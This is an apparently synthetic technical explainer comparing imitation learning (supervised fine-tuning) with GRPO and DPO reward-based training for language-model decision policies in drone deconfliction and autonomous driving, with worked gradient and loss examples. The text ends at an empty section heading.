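# Imitation learning versus preference optimisation for safety-critical LLM decision policies

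## Language models as decision policies, and the two ways of training them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. LLMs are best known as chatbots, but text can also state a decision, and engineers have begun to use LLMs to choose actions for drones, cars and robots. In that role the model is a *policy*, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For example, a thermostat's rule of turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise is a policy.

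Developers have two main ways of training a language model to make decisions, and the choice between them matters most where a wrong action can hurt someone. One is to train the model to reproduce the actions of an expert, which may be a hand-written program. The other is to score several actions the model proposes and make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

### From a traffic situation to an action

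Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, trained a language model to keep small delivery drones apart. The drones' simulated routes over Frisco, Texas, merge and cross. At every time step, a program reads a drone's state from BlueSky, an air traffic simulator, and describes it in English. In one example, a drone is flying at 12.86 metres per second, below its desired speed, with about 3.3 kilometres to go to its next waypoint. Another drone is 1,549 metres away on the same route, and a third is 1,775 metres away on a different one. Both are ahead of it and faster. The program adds verbal labels to the numbers, such as "very safe" for these distances. The model is instructed to avoid collisions, but also not to slow down needlessly, because a slow drone blocks those behind it. It must reply with a fixed phrase followed by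 Accelerate, Hold or Decelerate.

The right answer here is Accelerate. It comes from a *rule-based expert*, a program of if-then rules that the researchers wrote to imitate a human pilot or controller. Under these rules, a drone far from a waypoint speeds up if it is below its desired speed and no other drone is within a set safety distance. It slows down if another drone is ahead of it and within that distance.

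Flight-control software then turns the word into motion, so the language model doesn't control the motors directly. Robots commonly have such layers. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-rotor drone whose planner revises its path about 10 times a second, while the flight controller beneath it runs about 200 times a second. A language model is slower than either. In Sharifi and colleagues' work, one short reply to one drone took roughly 0.2 seconds, and the time grew in proportion to the number of drones.

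A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Since the opening phrase of the reply is fixed, the decision depends almost entirely on the last word. The model might give Accelerate 0.7, Hold 0.2 and Decelerate 0.1, and those three numbers are the policy's output for that situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats each token as a separate action and the text so far as the state. For a three-way choice, it is simpler to treat the whole reply as one action. The two views are consistent because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

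A policy's output can be numbers instead of words. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a camera image and a text description of a simulated car's speed and surroundings. A small added network then computes throttle and steering values from the model's internal state.

### The vocabulary of training

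*Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. It gives the model language and general knowledge but no particular skill at keeping drones apart. The pretrained model of Sharifi and colleagues matched the expert's decision in only 27% of test cases. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a narrower task.

Fine-tuning every weight in a model takes a lot of memory, so the drone and car projects both used *LoRA adapters* (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. The drone project used adapters of rank 8. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, an adapter of that rank has 64,000 trainable weights, compared with 16 million frozen ones in the original matrix.

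*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model on pairs of prompts and answers, raising the likelihood of each answer given its prompt. When the answers are an expert's actions, SFT is *imitation learning*, specifically *behaviour cloning*, which learns to map situations to actions directly from examples. Gammelli and colleagues note that the expert may be a human operator or an existing control policy. The rule-based programs used for drones and cars are examples of existing control policies.

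The other method needs a *reward*, a number that measures how good an action is. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimisation), the model samples a group of answers to the same prompt, and a program gives each one a reward. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

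The source of the reward matters a great deal. A *label-matching reward* is given when the candidate equals the expert's action. A *rule-checking reward* is given when the candidate satisfies written rules, whether or not the expert would have done the same. An *outcome reward* depends on what happens afterwards, such as whether a collision follows. Sharifi and colleagues used label-matching, with a second term for replies whose wording resembled the reference answer. Dagda and colleagues combined a check against parts of the UK Highway Code with a penalty for straying from the expert's throttle and steering. They also gave their model a *warm start*, a stage of SFT before reward-based training.

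Training of either kind moves a model away from where it started, and *KL divergence* measures how far. For the distribution $P$ after training and $Q$ before it,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

If the three drone actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before training and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 after it, the divergence is about 0.20 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, so that training cannot raise the score by moving the model arbitrarily far from its original distribution.

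There are also two ways to test the result. An *open-loop test* presents recorded situations one at a time and scores each decision. Dagda and colleagues ran this kind of test on about 3,600 held-out images. In a *closed-loop test*, the policy's actions affect the situations it faces next. Sharifi and colleagues ran both kinds. In their closed-loop test, the model steered drones through BlueSky, and they counted *near mid-air collisions* (NMACs), events in which two aircraft come closer than a set minimum distance. A policy can do well on an open-loop test and badly on a closed-loop one, because the open-loop test never shows it the consequences of its own mistakes.

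### What "preference optimisation" means here

The name "preference optimisation" is misleading here, because in most writing about language models a preference is somebody's judgement that one answer is better than another. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) starts from such judgements. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how evaluators pick the better output in each pair, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions then serve as the reward. *Direct Preference Optimisation* (DPO) skips the second model and trains directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

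In the drone project, a program checks whether the sampled action matches the expert's label, and nobody compares pairs. Sharifi and colleagues nonetheless call GRPO "preference-based" because it favours some candidates over others within a group. Dagda and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the drone project, call the same algorithm reinforcement learning. Lambert does too, listing it among the policy-gradient algorithms, which shift a policy's parameters towards actions with better scores. Lambert also distinguishes preference fine-tuning from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer. Under that distinction, the drone training belongs with verifiable rewards.

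Both names partly fit. The method is reinforcement learning in that the model tries its own actions and rewards determine which become more likely. In reinforcement learning, however, an action usually changes the world, and the learner must then act in the changed world. In the drone training, the episode ends once the reply is scored, a one-step setting that the literature calls a *bandit* problem. The word "preference" fits only in the limited sense that better-scored answers become more likely at the expense of worse ones.

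In comparisons with imitation, "preference optimisation" usually means GRPO with scores from a program. Findings about RLHF or DPO do not necessarily apply to it. A model that predicts human choices can be wrong in ways that a program comparing two labels cannot. The program's scores are still limited by the quality of its labels or rules.

### Three choices behind every method

A cleaner way to compare training methods ignores their names. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, describe each one by three choices: whose situations the model trains on, whose actions it trains on, and what weight each example gets. (They needed the scheme to place their own method, a descendant of the older algorithm DAgger, among its rivals.) In symbols, training maximises

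$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_s,\;a\sim p_a}\big[\,w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big],$$

sometimes minus a penalty such as KL divergence. Here $p_s$ is the source of situations $s$, $p_a$ the source of actions $a$, $w$ the weight, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ the probability that the model gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. SFT and policy-gradient reinforcement learning fill in the blanks as follows.

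| Method | Situations | Actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (behaviour cloning) | those the expert reaches | the expert's | 1 for every example |
| Policy-gradient reinforcement learning | those the model itself reaches | the model's own | the advantage |

When the expert decelerates, SFT raises the probability of Decelerate with weight 1. GRPO might sample Hold, Hold, Accelerate and Decelerate. The drone project's action reward is 0.5 for a match and −0.5 for a miss, so the group averages −0.25. Leaving aside the term for wording, Decelerate gets a weight of 0.75 and each of the other three samples gets −0.25. If all four samples had been Hold, every weight would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing about the action from that prompt.

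The table needs one correction for the drone case, where GRPO drew its prompts from the same log as SFT, recorded while the rule-based expert was flying. The actions and the weights changed, but the situations were still the expert's. Dagda and colleagues also used recorded scenes, with their model sampling four candidate controls for each. This matters because of *covariate shift*, the difference between the situations in the training data and those that a trained policy brings about itself. Li and colleagues consider it the main weakness of SFT and say that reinforcement learning avoids it. However, reinforcement learning avoids it only when the model trains on situations it has reached by its own actions, not when it samples several answers to a recorded situation.

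### What "safety-critical" adds

Where mistakes cause harm, an average score can hide the cases that matter. The driving policy that Dagda and colleagues trained by SFT alone passed 92.9% of the rule checks in their test, but it kept to a safe speed on icy roads only 43.6% of the time and never slowed down as required in scenes where it had to give way to pedestrians. Because the overall violation rate was about 7%, those pedestrian scenes can have made up no more than about 7% of the test. The data was part of the problem. The rule-based driver that supplied the demonstrations did not always obey the Highway Code, so a more faithful copy of it would have repeated its faults.

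Errors also differ greatly in severity. A drone that holds its speed when it could have accelerated loses a few seconds and perhaps delays the one behind, whereas a drone that accelerates towards another at a crossing may hit it. Plain SFT doesn't account for this difference, because it raises the likelihood of the expert's answer regardless of which wrong answer loses probability. A reward could penalise the dangerous mistake far more heavily, which is one of the better arguments for using rewards at all. In the drone project, however, every wrong action reduced the action reward by the same 0.5.

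Gammelli and colleagues warn that exploration by trial and error can be costly or unsafe, especially for robots that work close to people, and that a badly designed reward can lead to unwanted behaviour. The drone and car projects did no such exploration on real vehicles. During training, Dagda and colleagues used a simple equation of motion to project each candidate action a short way ahead, without executing it in the simulator, and scored the result with the rule checker. This is safe and takes little computation, but the score is only as accurate as the projection.

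The choice between imitation and reward-based training for such policies depends on three questions. The first is *generalisation*, or whether the policy still chooses well *out of distribution*, in situations that differ from the training data in a stated respect, such as wording, layout or difficulty. The second is *exploration*, or whether training can discover good actions that the expert never demonstrated. The third is *preservation*, or whether fine-tuning on a narrow task leaves intact the safety behaviour that a pretrained model often has from earlier training, such as declining harmful requests.

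## Imitating a rule-based expert by likelihood

*A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) traces imitation learning back to Pomerleau's original work on behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning needs only pairs of situations and actions. When the expert is a program, a computer can produce as many pairs as training requires. That matters for delivery drones, because their operators rarely publish flight data.

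### From simulated traffic to training pairs

Sharifi and colleagues generated their own traffic in simulated scenarios, each with 20 to 30 drones on four to six routes, two merging points and one intersection. They used two types of drone, with performance figures based on Google's Wing drone and Amazon's MK30. The faster type can fly at about 45 metres per second and sense other drones up to 1,000 metres away, while the slower one reaches about 30 metres per second and senses up to 750 metres.

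The rule-based expert picks an action for a drone at every time step. A drone counts as "near" its next waypoint if the remaining distance is at most a set safety distance.

| Position | Traffic | Expert's action |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the waypoint | No drone within the safety distance | Accelerate if below the desired speed, otherwise Hold |
| Far | A drone ahead within the safety distance | Decelerate |
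| Far | A drone behind within the safety distance | Accelerate |
| Near the waypoint | A drone ahead, on the same route or another | Decelerate |
| Near | A drone ahead within a shorter "collision distance" | The faster drone accelerates and the slower one decelerates; at equal speeds the choice is random and the other drone gets the opposite action |
| Near | No drone ahead within the safety distance | Accelerate |
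| Anywhere | The chosen action would break a speed limit | Hold |

The simulator logs each state together with the expert's action. In one published record, a drone is flying at 34.98 metres per second, slightly above its desired speed of 33.44. It is 4,760 metres from an intersection, and the two drones ahead of it are 502 and 1,075 metres away. The expert's action is Hold. If the safety distance is less than 502 metres, this follows from the first rule, because the drone is far from the waypoint, has no other drone close to it and does not need to speed up.

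This procedure produced more than 38,000 pairs in under ten minutes. A second program turned each record into a prompt like the one described earlier. The published prompt omits some of the logged information, such as the estimated time to collision. Each training answer has the form "The recommended action is: Hold", with the action changing from case to case. SFT made one pass through the data, which took about six hours on two graphics cards.

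### The loss and its gradient

For a situation $x$ and the expert's answer $y$, made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, SFT minimises the negative log-likelihood

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

averaged over the training pairs. The loss is zero when the model gives the expert's answer a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The fixed words can wait. For now, the reply is a single choice among three actions.

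Suppose the model assigns probability 0.70 to Accelerate, 0.28 to Hold and 0.02 to Decelerate, and the expert's label is Decelerate. The loss is $-\ln 0.02 = 3.91$. If the label were Accelerate, the loss would be $-\ln 0.70 = 0.36$.

The model computes its probabilities from raw scores called *logits*, one for each action, through the softmax function $p_a = e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. Substituting this into the loss gives $-z_y+\ln\sum_b e^{z_b}$, and differentiating gives

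$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_a}=p_a-\mathbf{1}[a=y],$$

a result that *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) uses as its starting point. The gradient is each action's probability, minus 1 for the expert's action. Here it is (0.70, 0.28, −0.98). Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of Decelerate and lowers the other two.

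If one step subtracted this gradient directly from the logits, the new probabilities would be about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.09. Decelerate becomes more than four times as likely, and Hold gains a little because Accelerate loses so much. Real training instead changes the weights that produce the logits, in far smaller steps.

A label has little effect on training when the model already assigns it high probability. If the model gives the expert's action a probability of 0.98, the gradient on that action's logit has a magnitude of only 0.02. The largest corrections therefore come from labels to which the model assigns low probability, and emergency actions are often among them.

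In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion from reinforcement learning. They show that the SFT gradient equals a policy gradient in which the reward is 1 for matching the expert and 0 otherwise, divided by the model's probability of the expert's action. If the model had to try Decelerate before learning from it, it would do so about once in fifty attempts. Dividing by that probability, 0.02, multiplies the reward by fifty, which cancels out the rarity. This is an advantage of imitation in emergencies, because the model is given the right answer even if it would almost never have tried it.

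The drawback is that a wrong label can be as improbable as an informative one. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that SFT corrects the model equally hard whether an improbable token carries new information or is noise. Wu and colleagues blame SFT's limited generalisation on the division by the token's probability, and cancel it by multiplying each token's loss by that probability. With this change, one small model gained 15.7 points over its pretrained version on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 2.1 points under ordinary SFT.

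For a drone, the same change would cut the gradient on Decelerate from 0.98 to about 0.02. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* derives the general result that the gradient of the modified loss is almost zero when the model gives the label almost no probability. Wu and colleagues tested their method on mathematics, code and reasoning about images. Many wordings are acceptable in these tasks, so an unlikely token is often just a matter of style, but an unlikely Decelerate in a collision-avoidance log may be the most important label in the data.

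### What the loss leaves out

SFT doesn't penalise a dangerous mistake more than a mild one. In the worked example, the loss would still have been 3.91 if the model had given Hold a probability of 0.70 and Accelerate 0.28. Giving the whole example more weight doesn't help, because it scales all three pushes equally. The training objective would need a separate penalty for each wrong action, which would make it close to a reward function.

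The fixed words in the reply also make the training loss harder to interpret. The reply has roughly seven tokens, depending on the tokeniser, and only one of them carries the decision. Training software commonly reports the average loss per token. A model that has learned the opening phrase but assigns equal probability to the three actions has a loss of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ on the action word and almost zero on the rest, for an average of about 0.16. A low, smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to make decisions.

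The fixed words in the drone replies do little harm to training itself. Their gradients soon vanish, and because they appear in every example, including them in the average loss scales all the updates equally. Fixed words are more of a problem in longer answers. In *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to use software tools and gave less weight to stock phrases. To find these phrases, they shuffled answers among prompts, briefly trained a model on the mismatched pairs and checked which words became easier to predict. Emphasising the remaining words raised one model's average score on four benchmarks from 52.5 to 59.3.

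Dropping the other words altogether can make a model less reliable at following the required format. When Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained only on final answers, accuracy improved in four of five models, but one model that had followed the format almost every time on a set of school mathematics problems then did so only 59% of the time. They solved this by training on whole replies first and then on the answers alone. A drone controller can more simply write the opening phrase itself and have the model generate only the last word.

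Finally, ordinary situations greatly outnumber emergencies. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, divide a set of demonstrations into distinct behaviours and show that the behaviour-cloning objective becomes

$$\sum_i \rho_i\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big],$$

where $\pi_i$ is the expert's policy for behaviour $i$ and $\rho_i$ is that behaviour's share of the data. An error in a behaviour counts in proportion to how often the behaviour occurs, not how much it matters. In the driving logs that Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *RedLight-VLA*, used, hard braking made up about 1.5% of frames. Even if a model had a loss of 3.91 on every one of those frames, they would add only 0.06 to the average.

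A rare action gets a strong push during training, but the model can still fail to learn when to take it if emergencies look like ordinary situations. If the model can tell them apart, the ordinary examples soon stop producing much gradient, and the rare ones keep pushing until the model learns them or training ends. Suppose instead that 1,000 prompts look alike and the expert decelerates in 15 of them. Training settles where the model gives Decelerate a probability of 0.015, because 15 upward pushes of 0.985 then balance 985 downward pushes of 0.015. A policy that always takes its most probable action would not decelerate in any of the 1,000 cases.

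### Reweighting and balanced sampling

The usual remedies are to multiply the loss on rare examples or to show them more often, which has the same effect on average. *FlowDrive* (2025) groups driving examples by scenario, such as merging or turning, or by the shape of the path driven, and samples the rarer groups more often.

Sudhakar and colleagues change the loss instead. Their program uses the human driver's next actions to identify frames that precede braking or pulling away, and gives those frames a higher weight, up to 15. It then rescales the weights to average 1, because the extra weight would otherwise act like a higher learning rate. In the example of 1,000 similar prompts, a weight of 15 on the emergencies would raise the probability of Decelerate from 0.015 to about 0.19. That makes the policy more cautious in all 1,000 cases, including the 985 in which the expert didn't slow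 down.

The evidence for reweighting is mixed. Sudhakar and colleagues combined it with extra training on traffic-light states and stop-line positions. The share of predicted paths that overran the stop line at a red light fell from 7.3% to 6.8%, while false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. They didn't measure either rate for reweighting alone, and the extra training by itself raised false stops to 4.0%, so reweighting may not have caused the increase. The test was also open-loop. *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a clearer gain in CARLA, a driving simulator. With only ten training routes, giving rare actions more weight was crucial to learning to drive correctly, particularly in a town the model had not seen.

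Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, found the opposite in the same simulator. Weighting each target speed by its rarity lowered the driving score, which combines progress along a route with penalties for infractions, from 85 to 82. The most common target speed was zero, which covers both routine waiting at red lights and stopping for pedestrians. The weights therefore reduced the importance of every stop, including those that prevent collisions.

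The drone data could have the same problem. Near a waypoint, the rules assign the label Decelerate whenever another drone is ahead, so that label may be common in dense traffic. Sharifi and colleagues don't publish a count of the three labels, so readers can't tell whether frequency weights would emphasise or suppress emergencies. The logged time to collision would probably be a better basis for weights than the label.

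Giving more weight to tokens that the model assigns low probability is riskier still. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) tried this with *focal loss* while mixing SFT with reinforcement learning, and training became unstable and performance collapsed. Parekh and colleagues conclude that the right balance depends on how hard each behaviour is to learn and how accurately the policy must perform it, and frequency alone does not determine either.

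### Limits set by the expert

Gavenski and colleagues prefer the word "teacher" to "expert", because the demonstrator need not be good at the task. Likelihood training copies the demonstrator's faults as faithfully as its skills, as the Highway Code violations in Dagda and colleagues' demonstrations illustrate. The drone rules may also have a fault, because two of them overlap. Near a waypoint, one rule requires a drone to decelerate for any drone ahead, while another requires it to accelerate if the drone ahead is very close and slower. Sharifi and colleagues say that the program checks the rules in sequence, and in the published order the acceleration rule would never apply. If that rule takes priority instead, a fast drone may speed up towards a slower one directly ahead on its own route, and SFT would teach the model to do the same.

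An expert can also perform well and still produce poor demonstrations, typically because it uses information that the learner lacks. Zimmerlin and colleagues started with a rule-based driver that slowed for pedestrians still hidden behind parked cars. They changed it to brake later and harder, when the pedestrian was in plain view. Models trained on the new demonstrations hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, although the expert's own collision rate stayed the same.

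*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea more widely. It stopped the expert from reacting to anything outside the learner's view and made it drive more cautiously at night and in heavy rain. The learner's driving score on long routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1, while the expert's own score did not change. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) also found this pattern outside driving, in policies trained to assign arriving patients to doctors. Experts that planned for uncertain arrivals produced better policies than experts that were given the arrivals in advance.

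Some labels are impossible to learn however much data there is. Three kinds are relevant to the drone rules.

Sharifi and colleagues call their rules deterministic, but when two close drones have equal speeds, the choice between Accelerate and Decelerate is random. A model can do no better than give each action a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Drones of the same type often cruise at the same speed, so exact ties are not rare. In the published record described above, the drone and one of the two ahead of it are both flying at exactly 34.98 metres per second.

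**Joint assignments.** After the toss, the program gives the other drone the opposite action. That drone's label therefore depends on a random draw that is not in its prompt. If two copies of the model each choose at random, they will pick the same action half the time, whereas the expert always assigns opposite actions. A fixed convention, such as letting the drone with the lower identification number go first, would make the behaviour learnable if the prompt included those numbers.

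The prompt may leave out information that the expert uses. Under one rule, a drone must accelerate when another is close behind, but the log and the prompt describe only the two nearest drones ahead. When the drone is already at its desired speed, the expert would choose Hold without this rule, so two identical prompts could have different labels. It's unclear how often this happens, if at all, since Sharifi and colleagues also say that the expert considers only drones ahead. Zimmerlin and colleagues had a clear case of the same problem. Their car had to give way to emergency vehicles approaching from behind, but it had no rear camera.

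These labels limit how accurate a learner can be. If ties were settled by coin toss in 10% of the test cases, even a perfect learner would agree with the expert only 95% of the time. The fine-tuned drone model agreed in 88% of held-out cases, but without a count of the ties, it's impossible to tell how much of the 12% disagreement is due to model error.

Some prompts also include information that a real drone wouldn't have. The example prompt describes other drones 1,549 and 1,775 metres away, but even the stronger type of drone can sense only up to 1,000 metres. A policy trained on such prompts may depend on information that it won't have in flight.

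### Why not run the rules directly?

If a program can label every state, engineers could put that program on the drone instead of training a model to imitate it. This objection is hard to answer in the drone project. The rules, together with the simulation, produced more than 60 labels a second, while the language model produces about five. A short list of rules is also much easier to inspect than a network with seven billion weights. Sharifi and colleagues tested their models among drones that followed the rules, but did not test a fleet flown by the rules alone. They leave comparisons with established rule-based methods to future work.

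The case for imitation is stronger where the expert can't run in real use. In CARLA, the rule-based driver reads the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles from the simulator, which a car on the road can't do, while the learner has only cameras and other sensors. Nguyen and colleagues' best learner scored 62 on long routes, against 73 for the expert. SimLingo, a driving model built on a language model, scored 22. Imitation can produce a weaker but usable policy where the rules can't run. The drone project is different because its prompts come from the same simulator records that the rules use.

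Speed can also justify imitation. Gawas and colleagues discuss experts that are optimisation programs, which may take seconds or minutes to make a decision that a trained model can approximate in milliseconds. Imitation doesn't save time for the drones, because their rules run faster than the language model.

Another plausible argument for a language model is that it can accept input that rules can't, such as a controller's spoken request or a written notice about a closed route. The drone experiments don't test this, because a program wrote every prompt from numbers that the rules could already use. A pretrained model might also handle cases that its designers forgot, but the experiments don't test that either. Sharifi and colleagues describe rule-based approaches as inflexible, but they took their test labels from the same rules, so a better answer than the expert's would have counted as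 an error.

The remaining argument is that imitation prepares a model for reward-based training, and some evidence supports it. Wu and colleagues cite a comparison by Chu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning generalised better than SFT but still needed SFT beforehand to stabilise the format of the model's answers. But too much imitation can concentrate the model's probability on a few answers and leave later training with little variety to explore, according to *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

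## Learning from sampled candidates and scalar rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains a model on answers it samples itself, so it needs only a way to score them, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs the right answer to every training prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for training a language model on mathematics problems. GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO saves memory and computation by using the average reward of several answers to the same prompt instead.

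### One update, step by step

For each prompt $x$, the current model $\pi_{\text{old}}$ samples $K$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_K$, and a program gives each one a reward $R_i$. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. Sharifi and colleagues had less memory and used four. The advantage of an answer is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}.$$

The division is optional, and the drone project's formula leaves it out.

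In the earlier group of Hold, Hold, Accelerate and Decelerate, the advantages were 0.75 for Decelerate, the expert's action, and −0.25 for each of the other samples. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.43, and dividing the advantages by it gives 1.73 and −0.58.

Training then maximises

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

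This version, from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), treats each answer as a unit, which suits a single decision, whereas the original computes a ratio for every token.

The likelihood ratio $\rho_i$ starts at 1. At that point, the gradient on an action's logit is the sum of the advantages of the samples that chose it, divided by $K$. The terms containing the model's current probabilities cancel because the advantages sum to zero. If the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, the gradient is 0.19 for Decelerate, −0.06 for Accelerate and −0.13 for Hold. Hold's logit is pushed down more than Accelerate's only because the model happened to sample Hold twice.

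Sampling is slow, so developers often make several updates with the same group, and $\rho_i$ drifts away from 1. Clipping limits the drift. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a sample stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if its advantage is negative. The limit is relative, so it is much tighter for rare actions. An action with a probability of 0.70 can reach 0.84 before clipping takes effect, but an action at 0.02 can reach only 0.024. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per group, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect.

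The last term penalises movement away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence from the samples as $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-\ln(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)-1$. If the reference model gives Decelerate a probability of 0.02 and the trained model gives it 0.04, that sample contributes 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. Multiplying by the paper's $\beta$ of 0.04 reduces this to less than 0.01.

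*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this penalty is unnecessary when a rule-based program computes the reward. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the learned reward model is accurate, but a program that checks mathematical answers stays accurate when the model moves away from them. The argument is weaker for Dagda and colleagues' driving project. Their checker predicts a car's motion with a formula that ignores tyre slip, so it is probably least accurate for the most violent manoeuvres.

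### Dr. GRPO, GDPO and DPO

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant of GRPO. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists three changes: removing the KL penalty, the division by the standard deviation and the division by answer length. Dividing by length penalises each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one, so models drift towards long wrong answers. This bias hardly matters for drone replies, which all consist of the same few words.

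Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick (2026) work out the exact effect for right-or-wrong rewards in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If $k$ of the $K$ samples are right, the size of the GRPO update is proportional to the standard deviation, $\sqrt{k(K-k)}/K$. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so its update is proportional to the square of that number. In groups of 64, the update for an even split is 4 times as large as for a single right answer under GRPO, and 16 times as large under Dr. GRPO. In groups of four, it is 1.2 and 1.3 times as large. With groups as small as the drone project's, the division does little more than change the learning rate.

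Dividing by the group's standard deviation can do more harm when rewards are graded. If three candidates score 0.70 and the fourth scores 0.71, the fourth has an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it were the only right answer in the group under right-or-wrong scoring.

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) is for training with several rewards. GRPO adds the rewards up and then normalises the total, so different combinations of rewards can receive the same advantage, and the model can't learn to tell them apart. *GDPO* (2026) instead normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results and rescales them over the whole batch. In a tool-calling task, GDPO learned both the required format and the right content better than GRPO did.

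Separate normalisation has a cost when one of the rewards is about safety. Dagda and colleagues applied it to a rule score and a penalty for straying from the expert's controls. Suppose that one traffic rule applies and the model samples four candidates:

| Candidate | Rule score | Imitation penalty | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rule, close to the expert | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 2 |
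| Keeps the rule, further away | 1 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Breaks the rule, close to the expert | −1 | 0.01 | −0.98 | 0 |
| Breaks the rule, further away | −1 | 0.04 | −1.01 | −2 |

Under GRPO, a candidate's score depends almost entirely on whether it follows the rule. Under GDPO, a candidate that breaks the rule but stays close to the expert scores as well as one that follows the rule but strays slightly. To prioritise the rule, a developer would have to give it a larger weight after normalisation.

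DPO needs neither sampling nor numerical scores during training, only pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. The policy that maximises the reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\ln Z(x)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the chance that a judge prefers $y_w$ is $\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, with $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, it cancels, and the loss is

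$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, presents it as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning.

A rule-based expert could supply preference pairs for DPO, for example with Decelerate preferred to Accelerate. The gradient would then raise the logit of Decelerate, lower that of Accelerate by the same amount and leave that of Hold unchanged. At the start of training, the gradient on each of the first two logits has magnitude $\beta/2$, however improbable Decelerate is. A developer could also give a dangerous mistake more weight by including more pairs that reject it. Neither the drone project nor the car project tried DPO.

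### How the update compares with imitation

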